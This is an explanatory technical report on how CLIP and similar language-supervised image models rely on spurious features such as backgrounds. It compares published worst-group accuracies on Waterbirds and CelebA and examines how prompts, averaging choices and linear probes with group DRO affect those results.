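# Spurious correlations in CLIP and other language-supervised image models

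## How CLIP classifies images and how spurious correlations mislead it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an image-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2021. Most earlier image classifiers learned from photographs that people had sorted by hand into a fixed list of categories. CLIP learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet, and it can sort new images into whatever categories a user writes down. Other groups have since built similar models, such as SigLIP and MetaCLIP. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares 194 publicly available ones. This report calls all of these models language-supervised image models. Engineers use them for image search and content moderation, and as the part of larger chat models that processes images.

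A spurious correlation is an association between a category and something that merely tends to appear with it. For example, photographs of gulls usually contain sea. A model that relies on the sea to identify gulls will classify most of them correctly but miss a gull in a car park, and such errors may barely lower its average score. CLIP makes errors of this kind on some types of image, and how they arise depends on how it learns.

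### Training on images and their captions

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding, and the text encoder does the same for text. Both embeddings have the same length, so a simple calculation can compare them. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two networks together, from scratch, on the single task of matching each image in a batch to its caption.

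One training step goes as follows. The encoders embed N images and their N captions (N was 32,768) and rescale every embedding to length one. The dot product of an image embedding $u_i$ and a text embedding $v_j$ is then their cosine similarity, $s_{ij}$, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. All the similarities together fill an N × N table with the true pairs on its diagonal. Training adjusts both networks to raise the diagonal entries relative to everything else in their row and column, by lowering this loss:

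$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image i, out of N captions. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for caption i. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in similarity changes the probabilities, and training adjusts it along with the model's other parameters.

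This loss does not indicate which part of a picture a caption describes. Any visible property that helps the model tell the right caption from the other 32,767 will lower the loss. If captions containing "pelican" mostly come with pictures of the sea, then the sea is useful evidence for "pelican", and training does not discourage the model from using it. Radford and colleagues first tried to make the model predict each caption word by word, but gave that up because it learned too slowly. Matching whole captions is easier, partly because the model needs only enough information to rule out the other captions in the batch.

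### Classifying with written class names

After training, the same machinery works as a classifier. The user writes a short text for each class, the prompt, typically "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder embeds every prompt $t_c$, the image encoder embeds the image $x$, and the predicted class is the one whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding:

$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \cos\big(f(x),\,g(t_c)\big)$$

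where $f$ is the image encoder and $g$ the text encoder. This is zero-shot classification, so named because it uses no labelled examples from the task.

Radford and colleagues point out that this rule is a linear classifier. Its weights are the text embeddings, which the text encoder produces from descriptions of the classes. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the image's position along a single direction in the embedding space, the difference between the two text embeddings.

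The wording of the prompt therefore matters a lot. A bare class name can be ambiguous. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine, and "boxer" may mean a dog or an athlete. A fuller prompt, such as "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet", removes the ambiguity. Users can also average the embeddings of many differently worded prompts for the same class, as Radford and colleagues did with 80 templates for ImageNet.

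### Core features, spurious features and groups

A core feature is a property of the image that defines the class, such as the bird itself. A spurious feature often accompanies the class without defining it. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a feature that correlates with the class but has no causal relationship to it. A spurious feature becomes a shortcut when a model uses it to classify images, and only then does the correlation do harm.

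To catch a shortcut, researchers divide the test images into groups. A group contains all images that share one class and one value of the spurious feature, so two classes and two kinds of background give four groups. In the conflicting groups the spurious feature points to the wrong class. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group comes out lowest:

$$\text{WGA}(h)=\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}[h(x)=y]$$

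Here $D_g$ is the set of test images in group g, and the bracket equals 1 when the classifier $h$ is right and 0 when it is wrong. Each additional spurious feature increases the number of groups. Sarridis and colleagues use a benchmark of cars that varies both the background and a second object in the scene, which makes eight groups, and a model scores well only if it relies on neither feature.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

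Two datasets dominate this research. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the current versions of both in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study ordinary image classifiers, two years before CLIP appeared.

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. The photographs came from a collection that includes an exact outline of each bird. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land.

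A classifier that ignored the bird and used only the background would thus be right on 95% of the training images, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. In the test set, half the birds in each class are on land and half are on water, so that the rare groups contain enough images to measure. The same classifier would score 50% there. However, Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their training proportions when they report average test accuracy, which would bring the classifier's average back to 95%. An average on Waterbirds is hard to interpret without knowing how the groups were weighted.

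CelebA consists of real photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, and the spurious feature is gender, as recorded by the dataset's annotators. The training set has 162,770 images, including 22,880 of blond women and 1,387 of blond men. A classifier that labeled every man "not blond" and every woman correctly would be wrong on less than 1% of the training images. Researchers can't create extra images of blond men by pasting, as they can with birds, so CelebA's test set keeps roughly its original imbalance. But its photographs have no cut-out edges or implausible lighting, which might cause errors unrelated to the correlation.

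Unlike the models these datasets were made for, a zero-shot CLIP classifier is never trained on the Waterbirds or CelebA training images, so it cannot have learned from the 95% match between bird and background. If it relies on the background, it learned to do so from its web training data.

### Training a classifier on the embeddings

The training images come into play when someone fits a new classifier to the task. The cheap way is to leave CLIP's encoders frozen, compute each image's embedding once, and train something small on top. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, compare two such additions. A linear probe is a linear classifier that learns its weights from labelled embeddings, where zero-shot classification gets them from text. An adapter keeps the text. It is a small network that transforms the image embedding $u$ before the usual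 comparison with the class prompts:

$$a(u)=W_2^{\top}\,\sigma\big(W_1^{\top}u\big)$$

$W_1$ squeezes the embedding into fewer dimensions, σ sets negative values to zero, and $W_2$ expands the result to its original size.

Either can learn under different objectives. Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, minimises the average loss over all n training images, whatever their groups:

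$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

On Waterbirds the 56 waterbirds on land make up little more than 1% of that average, and a model can all but ignore them. Group DRO (for distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the average loss of the worst group instead:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

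where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group g. The 56 images now count for as much as thousands of others whenever theirs is the group with the highest loss. The price is that someone must label the group of every training image, though not of the test images.

Sagawa and colleagues also found that group DRO needs a limit on how closely the network fits the training data, such as a strong penalty on large weights or an early end to training. Without one, a large network can fit every training image perfectly, which brings the loss close to zero in all groups at once. Both objectives are then close to their minimum, so group DRO has almost nothing left to correct.

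### Why captions might separate an object from its setting

There are good reasons to expect that learning from captions produces fewer shortcuts than learning from category labels. One is that a caption can name several things in an image separately. A photograph labeled "cow" also shows grass, sky and perhaps a fence, and a model has to infer from examples which of these the label refers to. In a caption, the word "cow" appears alongside words for other things, and those words vary widely across millions of captions.

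Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, turn this intuition into mathematics. In their simplest model each image has one core feature $z_{core}$ (the cow) and one spurious feature $z_{spu}$ (the grass), of equal average strength. The class $y$ is +1 or −1, and in training the two features agree with probability $p$. Cows vary a lot in appearance, with variance $\sigma^2$, while grass hardly varies. After contrastive training with linear encoders, the similarity between an image and the prompt for class $y$ is approximately

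$$y\left[(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{core}+(2p-1)\,z_{spu}\right]$$

Variation among the cows makes CLIP rely more on the cow, because the loss also contrasts each image with the captions of other cow pictures. To match a brown, long-horned cow to its own caption, the model has to encode the details that distinguish that cow. Training on labels instead tends to make a model rely on the feature that varies least, which is the grass.

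Their other mechanism works across classes. Suppose every picture labelled "tree" has green leaves, but some pictures of wolves have bare trees in the background. A classifier trained on labels learns nothing about trees from the wolf pictures, but if their captions mention the bare trees, a contrastive model can learn that trees don't always have green leaves.

Both mechanisms need detailed captions. If the captions contain only the word "cow", the weight on the core feature in the formula drops from $1+\sigma^2$ to 1, while the weight on the grass stays at $2p-1$, which is also nearly 1 when cows almost always stand on grass. Xue and colleagues prove that the advantage across classes disappears as well when captions contain only labels.

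### Why they might not

Real captions are seldom as detailed as "a gull on water". *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) attributes the gaps to reporting bias, people's habit of leaving out whole types of information when they describe a picture.

What captions do mention also comes in clumps. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measure the clumping in LAION-400M, an open dataset of 400 million web images with captions that many reproductions of CLIP learned from. Their measure is pointwise mutual information:

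$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This measure compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would if captions combined words at random. It is high when the words appear together much more often than chance, even if each word is rare. It is an incomplete measure of what pictures contain because it doesn't count things the captions leave out, such as the sea behind a gull.

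Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, use a theoretical model similar to that of Xue and colleagues but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They too assume linear encoders, one core and one spurious feature, and a strong correlation between them. Their conclusion differs because they make a different assumption about how strong the background is relative to the object. Once the background is stronger by a factor of about $(\sigma^2+2)/2$, which is 1.5 for $\sigma^2=1$, the trained model errs on at least about half of the images whose background conflicts with the class. For a small bird in front of a large lake, a strong background seems the more natural assumption. Neither proof covers the deep, nonlinear encoders that people use in practice.

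In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that, under idealised conditions, contrastive training keeps exactly those features that captions report faithfully and drops those that captions omit or garble. If captions omit the background, the embedding therefore loses it, which is helpful, but the embedding also loses any core feature they omit, such as the shape of a bill. The proof assumes that every combination of features has some chance of occurring and that training reaches a perfect optimum. A perfect model can always find the gull, so it gains nothing from guessing "gull" from the sea. An imperfect model does gain from that guess when the bird is distant or half-hidden, which is the situation Wang and colleagues describe.

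### Two readings of a low worst-group score

A zero-shot classifier might score badly on waterbirds on land for either of two reasons. The image encoder may have recorded the forest but little about the bird, so the embedding lacks the core feature. Or the embedding may contain enough information about the bird, but the class prompts fail to pick it out.

A simplified picture shows how the two differ. Let $d$ be the text embedding for "waterbird" minus the one for "landbird", so that the classifier answers "waterbird" when the image embedding has a positive dot product with $d$. Suppose that one direction in the embedding space, $e_{bird}$, carries the kind of bird and another, $e_{bg}$, the kind of background. The score is then roughly

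$$b\,(e_{bird}\cdot d)+s\,(e_{bg}\cdot d)$$

where $b$ and $s$ are the amounts of bird and background information in the image's embedding, positive for water and negative for land. For a waterbird in a forest, $b$ is positive and $s$ negative. The answer comes out wrong if $b$ is close to zero, which is the first explanation. It also comes out wrong if $b$ is large but $d$ lies mostly along the background direction. The names of the classes make that quite possible, because "waterbird" and "landbird" contain the words for the two backgrounds. Sarridis and colleagues took care to avoid this trap on their car benchmark, where the classes are urban and country cars: their prompts say "sedan" or "pickup" and never "urban" or "country".

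Zhang and Ré raise the same question about frozen embeddings, whether they "even encode the information needed to classify all groups correctly". If the embeddings lack information about the bird, no prompt or linear probe can recover it, and the encoder itself must change. If the information is present, a better direction $d$ may be enough, either from new wording or from a small classifier trained on the same embeddings. Worst-group accuracy does not show which case applies, since both produce the same wrong answers on the same birds.

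## Measuring zero-shot accuracy group by group on Waterbirds and CelebA

Laboratories often report different group accuracies for the same zero-shot classifier on the same images, even though the test involves no training that could make the results differ. For CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the larger models OpenAI released, published worst-group accuracies range from 25.7% to 59.4% on Waterbirds and from 27.0% to 77.7% on CelebA. Readers need to know what each paper measured before using these figures to judge how much backgrounds reduce CLIP's accuracy.

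### The procedure

The tester chooses a checkpoint, writes a prompt for each class, classifies the test images, and only then uses the background labels to compute accuracy in each of the four groups. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) used the prompts "This is the image of a waterbird" and "This is the image of a landbird" in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*.

Most papers summarize the four results as the average accuracy $A$, the worst-group accuracy $W$ and the gap $A-W$. For ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, Zhang and Ré report an average accuracy of 87.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 25.7%, so the gap is 61.6 points. *SAGE* (2025) adds the harmonic mean, $2AW/(A+W)$, which is low whenever either accuracy is low. For Zhang and Ré's figures, it is 39.7%.

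Zero-shot accuracy does not vary by chance between runs. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that five runs of one zero-shot CLIP model on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% with a standard deviation of zero. If two teams report different accuracies for the same model, they must have used different weights, prompts, images or scoring.

### One set of answers, several averages

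Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, published all four group accuracies for OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds. Here they are beside the number of images in each group:

| Group | Accuracy (%) | Test images | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 88.3 | 642 | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds on land | 70.1 | 642 | 56 |
| Landbirds on water | 90.5 | 2,255 | 184 |
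| Landbirds on land | 99.1 | 2,255 | 3,498 |

An average is a weighted sum of the group accuracies $a_g$:

$$A=\sum_g w_g\,a_g,\qquad \sum_g w_g=1$$

Weighting the group accuracies by the number of test images in each group gives an average of 91.3%. Weighting by the number of training images, as Sagawa and colleagues do, gives 96.1%, and equal weights give 87.0%. A reader could not tell from any of these averages that accuracy on waterbirds on land is only 70.1%. With the training weights, that accuracy could fall to zero and the average would drop by less than one point.

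The choice of weights matters even more when accuracy is low on both conflicting groups. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) tested an open reproduction of CLIP, a ViT-B/16 trained on part of the LAION-2B web dataset. It scored 92.0% on waterbirds on water, 50.7% on waterbirds on land, 53.4% on landbirds on water and 94.8% on landbirds on land. The reported average of 72.7% is the plain mean of the four. Weighting each group by its share of the training set would raise the average to 92.1% and widen the gap between the average and the worst group from 22 points to 41. A gap therefore means little unless the paper says how it computed the average.

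Many papers omit or misleadingly describe how they weight the groups in their average accuracy, but readers can sometimes work it out from the reported figures. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) reports that a CLIP ResNet, a model with an older type of image encoder, scores 36.14% on the worst group and 92.89% on what it calls "average group accuracy". A plain mean of four groups can't exceed 84.0% when one of them is at 36.14%. Weighting the groups by their share of the test set is also implausible, because the model could then have made only about two mistakes on the 5,152 images outside the worst group. The average almost certainly weights the groups by their share of the training set. Setlur and colleagues also describe an average "across groups" that is too high to be a plain mean.

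### Why the published figures disagree

Worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on these weights, so they can't explain the disagreement over ViT-L/14. Two later papers, *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) and *Clarify* (2024), report figures close to Zhang and Ré's 25.7% on Waterbirds. But *Clarify* takes its zero-shot figures from an earlier paper by Adila and colleagues, which weakens the agreement as evidence. *SegDebias* (2025) reports a much higher figure, and Setlur and colleagues report a higher one still.

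| Zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds worst group (%) | Waterbirds average (%) | CelebA worst group (%) | CelebA average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | 25.7 | 87.3 | 62.1 | 71.9 |
| *Project-Probe-Aggregate* | 26.5 | 88.2 | 27.0 | 85.9 |
| *Clarify* | 27.3 | 88.7 | 74.3 | 80.6 |
| *SegDebias* | 45.3 | 84.4 | 72.8 | 87.6 |
| Setlur and colleagues | 59.4 | 92.0 | 77.7 | 81.1 |

No single difference explains the whole table, because the first three rows are within two points of each other on Waterbirds but differ by 47 points on CelebA.

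Prompts are the obvious explanation, and on CelebA they are probably a large part of it. "Blond" is a natural word to use in a caption, but people rarely caption a photograph "not blond", so each tester has to invent a description for that class. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, worst-group accuracy rose from 27.0% to 66.9% when the prompts also described the group, with no change to the model.

Prompt wording explains less of the difference on Waterbirds. Zhang and Ré tried several templates and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images, "This is a picture of a waterbird". Setlur and colleagues used almost the same sentence, but Zhang and Ré's result was 34 points lower. Small changes in wording can change CLIP's predictions, but different model weights seem the more likely cause. Setlur and colleagues call their model L/14 in one place and ViT-L/16 in another,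 and OpenAI never released a ViT-L/16 version of CLIP. They also cite two families of CLIP models, OpenAI's and a later one by Gadre and colleagues, without saying which produced the 59.4%.

The 70.1% from Ranasinghe and colleagues is higher again, but it comes from a different procedure. They used it to test their own model, which keeps track of where things are in an image, and scored OpenAI's CLIP the same way. They compared the embedding at each location with three categories (waterbird, landbird and background), whereas the standard procedure compares one embedding of the whole image with two prompts. They then discarded the locations that looked most like background and classified the image from the rest. The bird categories were averages over species names, such as "Laysan Albatross" and "Blue Jay", which avoids the words "water" and "land". Discarding background and avoiding those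 words should both help on conflicting images. They also warn that results vary substantially with the choice of prompts. The CLIP model they scored is probably a ViT-B/16, the size they use elsewhere, for which Zhang and Ré report 34.0% by the standard procedure.

#### Faults in the Waterbirds images

Some of the background photographs in Waterbirds already contain birds. If a landbird is pasted onto a picture of a lake with ducks, the image shows both classes, so "waterbird" is a defensible answer, but it is scored as wrong. On a matching background, the extra bird can help the classifier get the right answer. Both effects make CLIP look more dependent on the background than it is. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore rebuilt the dataset without such backgrounds. Their 50.7% is well above the 34.0% that Zhang and Ré report for a ViT-B/16, but they also used different weights, so we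 can't tell how much of the difference comes from the cleaner images.

The class labels also have a weakness. Ranasinghe and colleagues print species lists that class five kingfishers as landbirds, because they are neither seabirds nor waterfowl. Many people would call a belted kingfisher a waterbird, and a model that learned the word from captions may well do the same, so an error on that bird may have nothing to do with the background. Prompts made of species names avoid the problem but test a somewhat different skill.

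#### What the CelebA task is

Setlur and colleagues write that their CelebA task is to predict gender, with hair colour as the spurious feature, which would reverse the usual task.

Their results suggest that the description is a slip. They report average accuracies of 81.1% for gender, the supposed label, and 99.2% for hair colour, the supposed confounder. The other papers' averages for hair colour in the table above lie between 71.9% and 87.6%, a range that includes 81.1% but not 99.2%. Their linear classifier on the embeddings averages 95.0%, close to the 94.7% that Zhang and Ré get for hair colour with the same method. If the task was the usual one, the difference between 62.1% and 77.7% has some other cause. The first candidate is the prompts, which Setlur and colleagues don't publish for CelebA.

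### Separating the background from a preference for one class

A low worst-group score can combine two faults. The classifier may follow the background, or it may simply answer "landbird" too readily. A small change of prompt can cause the second fault by shifting every image's score in the same direction. It then lowers accuracy on waterbirds whatever stands behind them. To isolate the background, one can compare the two groups within each class:

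$$\Delta_y=a_{y,\text{matching}}-a_{y,\text{conflicting}}$$

For Balasubramanian and colleagues' model, the drop is 41.3 points for waterbirds and 41.4 for landbirds. This classifier relies heavily on the background and hardly favours either class. In Ranasinghe and colleagues' evaluation of OpenAI's CLIP, the drop is 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 for landbirds. CLIP is also more accurate on landbirds on either background, which suggests that it favours that answer.

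The worst group can also differ between models. Ranasinghe and colleagues also trained their own CLIP on 12 million image-caption pairs. Its accuracy on waterbirds falls from 80.2% on water backgrounds to 48.1% on land, and its accuracy on landbirds falls from 71.7% on land to 38.8% on water. The drops are nearly equal, at 32.1 and 32.9 points, but here the worst group is landbirds on water. If two papers report only worst-group accuracy, their figures may be for different groups.

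### Telling the classifier about the background

If CLIP confuses bird and background, the simplest remedy would be to mention the background in the prompt. Setlur and colleagues compared four ways of asking:

| What the prompts ask for | Waterbirds worst group (%) | Waterbirds average (%) | CelebA worst group (%) | CelebA average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label | 59.4 | 92.0 | 77.7 | 81.1 |
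| The label, ignoring the confounder | 61.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 90.3 |
| The label and the confounder | 57.4 | 88.2 | 78.5 | 83.1 |
| The confounder alone | 90.6 | 96.3 | 95.0 | 99.2 |

They conclude that telling the model to ignore the spurious feature did not substantively change worst-group accuracy. That is fair for Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy rose by two points, but too pessimistic for CelebA, where worst-group and average accuracy both rose by nine points.

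The gain doesn't mean that CLIP followed the instruction. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the chat model Qwen3-VL the request "Ignore the background for your answer", which a chat model can at least process as an instruction. CLIP's text encoder only turns the longer sentence into a different vector. If the extra words moved both class embeddings by the same amount, the difference between them wouldn't change, and the two classes would keep the same ranking for every image, apart from small effects of rescaling. The improvement on CelebA must therefore come from how the extra words combine with each class description. Setlur and colleagues don't publish the wording for either image dataset, so nobody can check whether a similar sentence would work as well.

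For the third row, they wrote one prompt for each combination, such as "This is the image of a waterbird in front of forest". Other papers call these group prompts, and their results vary. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, group prompts changed worst-group accuracy from 25.7% to 27.4% for Zhang and Ré, from 26.5% to 25.4% in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, and from 27.3% to 10.4% in the figures that *Clarify* quotes. On CelebA, they raised it in the first two papers and lowered it in the third. Describing the spurious feature does not reliably improve worst-group accuracy, and methods that choose or alter prompts more systematically need to improve on these results.

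The most informative result is in the last row, where the same model, given the prompts "Bird in front of water" and "Bird in front of a forest", identified the background correctly in at least 90.6% of the images in every group. The embedding clearly records the background, and ordinary text prompts are enough to extract it. A trained probe could test whether the embedding records the bird equally well.

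#### A theory of the confusion

Setlur and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an image has a core feature $x_r$, equal to the class $y=\pm1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a spurious feature $x_c$, equal to the background $c=\pm1$ with no noise. Each caption names either the class or the background, never both. When the two usually agree, the captions "waterbird" and "water" accompany nearly the same images, and the best linear text encoder gives them identical embeddings. The classifier for the bird and the classifier for the background are then one and the same:

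$$\hat y=\hat c=\operatorname{sign}\left(\frac{\sin\theta}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\,x_r+\cos\theta\;x_c\right)$$

The angle θ shrinks as the noise grows, so the background dominates. The theory predicts that when the bird and background conflict, the model will recognize the background almost perfectly and the bird less often than chance, even with unlimited training data. In the analysis by Xue and colleagues, variation among the objects had the opposite effect, because the captions described it and the model had to encode it.

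The measurements support only part of this. If the bird and background classifiers were identical, one that gets the background right in at least 90.6% of each group would get the bird right in at most 9.4% of the images where bird and background conflict. Setlur and colleagues measured at least 59.4% on those images, and even Zhang and Ré's 25.7% is well above 9.4%. CLIP's text encoder evidently separates "waterbird" from "water" to some degree, though not enough to prevent large errors.

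### What to state with a result

A worst-group figure is comparable with others only if its authors state the following:

- The exact checkpoint, including its training data and the resolution of the input images. "ViT-L/14" names an architecture that several sets of weights share.
- The full prompt for every class, including "not blond", and how the tester chose it. Choosing it by worst-group accuracy on validation images, as Zhang and Ré did, requires labelled images that a strict zero-shot test doesn't use.
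- The scoring rule, if it is anything other than the most similar prompt for the whole image.
- The version of the dataset, and which attribute is the target.
- The accuracy and number of test images for all four groups, and the weights behind any average.

The last item takes up only one line of a table. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) gives all four Waterbirds accuracies for each model, so a reader can recompute its averages exactly using the test group sizes. Those sizes also limit how much a small difference between two models can mean. The test set has 642 waterbirds on land, so an accuracy near 50% on that group has a 95% margin of error of about four points, and a two-point lead may not hold for other birds.

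## Testing whether the embedding contains the core feature

CLIP's embeddings contain information about the background of a Waterbirds image, since Setlur and colleagues could recover it with two plain prompts. Prompts are a poor way to test whether the embeddings represent the bird equally well, because a wrong answer may be due to the wording. A linear probe avoids this problem because it doesn't use prompts. The tester computes the embedding $u$ of every training image once, then searches for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ such that the sign of $w\cdot u+b$ gives the class.

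One probe that classifies new images correctly in all four groups is enough to prove that the embedding contains the core feature, but a failed probe is much weaker evidence that the feature is missing, because a better probe may exist.

### Three ways to fit the probe

Zhang and Ré trained ordinary probes on embeddings from CLIP's ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14. Average accuracy was at least 93.5% in every case, but worst-group accuracy was 7.9% and 65.9% respectively on Waterbirds, and 11.9% and 28.3% on CelebA. On CelebA, both models had much higher worst-group accuracy when used zero-shot, without a trained probe.

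A group-balanced probe gives every group equal weight. The usual method is deep feature reweighting (DFR), which researchers developed for ordinary image classifiers. As *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) describes it, DFR first trains a whole network in the ordinary way. It then computes embeddings for a held-out set with equally many images from each group, and fits a new last layer to them by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) calls DFR an "idealized" method because building the balanced set requires group labels. CLIP's encoder is already trained, so the first step is unnecessary.

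Balancing groups by discarding images wastes data. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, had nearly 10,000 held-out CelebA faces to draw from, but only 81 were of blond men, so a balanced subset of the four groups could hold at most 324 faces. They averaged the probes from ten such subsets to partly make up for the discarded images. Group DRO instead keeps all the training images and shifts weight towards whichever group has the highest loss.

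The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. In the first four rows, the zero-shot and ordinary results come from Zhang and Ré, and the other two columns come from *Project-Probe-Aggregate*.

| Embeddings and dataset | Zero-shot | Ordinary | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 36.6 | 7.9 | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 74.0 | 11.9 | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 25.7 | 65.9 | 89.7 | 90.8 |
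| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 62.1 | 28.3 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
| Setlur and colleagues, Waterbirds | 59.4 | 70.7 | – | 93.2 |
| Setlur and colleagues, CelebA | 77.7 | 54.8 | – | 90.8 |

Zhang and Ré also report results under the name DFR, but they guessed the groups from zero-shot errors, so those figures don't measure how well DFR can do with true group labels.

On ViT-L/14, group DRO raises worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 28.3% to 88.3% without changing the embeddings. The embeddings of most images therefore contained the information about hair and birds, but neither the prompts nor the ordinary probe extracted it. Results with group labels are also much more consistent between laboratories. For ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, the zero-shot figures in the table differ by 34 points, while the group DRO figures differ by less than three.

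Even group DRO does not necessarily find the best probe, so its accuracy can understate how well the embedding records the core feature. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* also tried a different loss with the true group labels. This version trains a linear classifier to predict the group, corrects each group's score for how common the group is, and adds up the weights of the groups that share a class. On the ResNet-50 embeddings it reached 86.8% on Waterbirds and 91.5% on CelebA, compared with 75.1% and 84.1% for group DRO.

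Part of the gain from group labels may come from correcting class imbalance rather than from reducing reliance on backgrounds or gender. Only 15% of the CelebA training faces are blond and only 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, so an ordinary probe may favour the more common class. Balancing the groups also balances the classes. A probe fitted to class-balanced data would separate the two effects, but the results above don't include one.

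### Why training can be worse than no training

The zero-shot classifier does not use CelebA's training set, so it cannot learn how few of the men in it are blond. The ordinary probe is trained on that set, and misclassifying every blond man barely lowers its average accuracy. The probe learns the correlation between hair color and gender in CelebA, which may be stronger than any correlation CLIP learned from the web.

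This also explains why ordinary training hurts on CelebA but usually helps on Waterbirds, with the ResNet-50 as the exception. Zero-shot CLIP relied so heavily on the background in Waterbirds that training on labelled birds helped, even though 95% of them were on the matching background. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* reports ordinary probes for three more CLIP models on Waterbirds, and each beats its model's zero-shot accuracy by at least nine points. On CelebA, zero-shot accuracy in Zhang and Ré's tests was only eight to ten points lower on the worst group than on average, so the probe had more room to reduce worst-group accuracy.

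How much each feature varies matters too. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyse logistic regression with a penalty $\tau\lVert w\rVert^2$ on the probe's weights $w$. Take the principal components of the embeddings, the uncorrelated directions along which they vary, and let $\lambda_k$ be the variance along direction $k$. If $v_k$ is the amount by which one standard deviation along that direction moves the probe's score, the penalty equals

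$$\tau\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

A feature that varies five times as widely can therefore move the score by the same amount with a twenty-fifth of the penalty on squared weights. If the background is such a feature, the probe will use it for most images. In simulations by Holstege and colleagues, the classifier relied on such a feature and used random noise to fit the few examples that conflicted with it, which doesn't help on new data.

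A test of this explanation whitened the embeddings, rescaling them so that every direction had the same variance. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points without using group labels. Standardising each coordinate instead, a routine step, lowered accuracy by about ten points. The encoder was a ResNet-50 trained on category labels, so the effect on CLIP may be larger or smaller.

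That sensitivity may help explain a large disagreement about CLIP. Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, report 61.4% for an ordinary probe on a CLIP ResNet, while Zhang and Ré report 7.9%. They probably used the same model, because their zero-shot accuracies are within half a point of each other. Dai and Joshi trained their probe for only one pass over the data, so it may not have come to rely fully on the background. Whatever the cause, the result of one ordinary probe is weak evidence about an encoder.

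### Larger and newer encoders

Setlur and colleagues compared CLIP models of three sizes (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14) pretrained on datasets of different sizes. As models and datasets grew, a probe trained with group DRO became more accurate on average and on the worst group, but the gap between average and worst-group accuracy in zero-shot classification stayed the same or widened. They conclude that scale improves the representation but that zero-shot classification doesn't benefit.

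Results for OpenAI's own models fit this pattern. From the smallest of the three to the largest, zero-shot worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 47.0% to 34.0% to 25.7%, while the accuracy of an ordinary probe goes from 56.8% to 66.5% to 65.9%. However, larger models also produce longer embeddings (768 numbers for ViT-L/14 and 512 for ViT-B/32), so some of the probe's improvement may come from having more parameters to fit.

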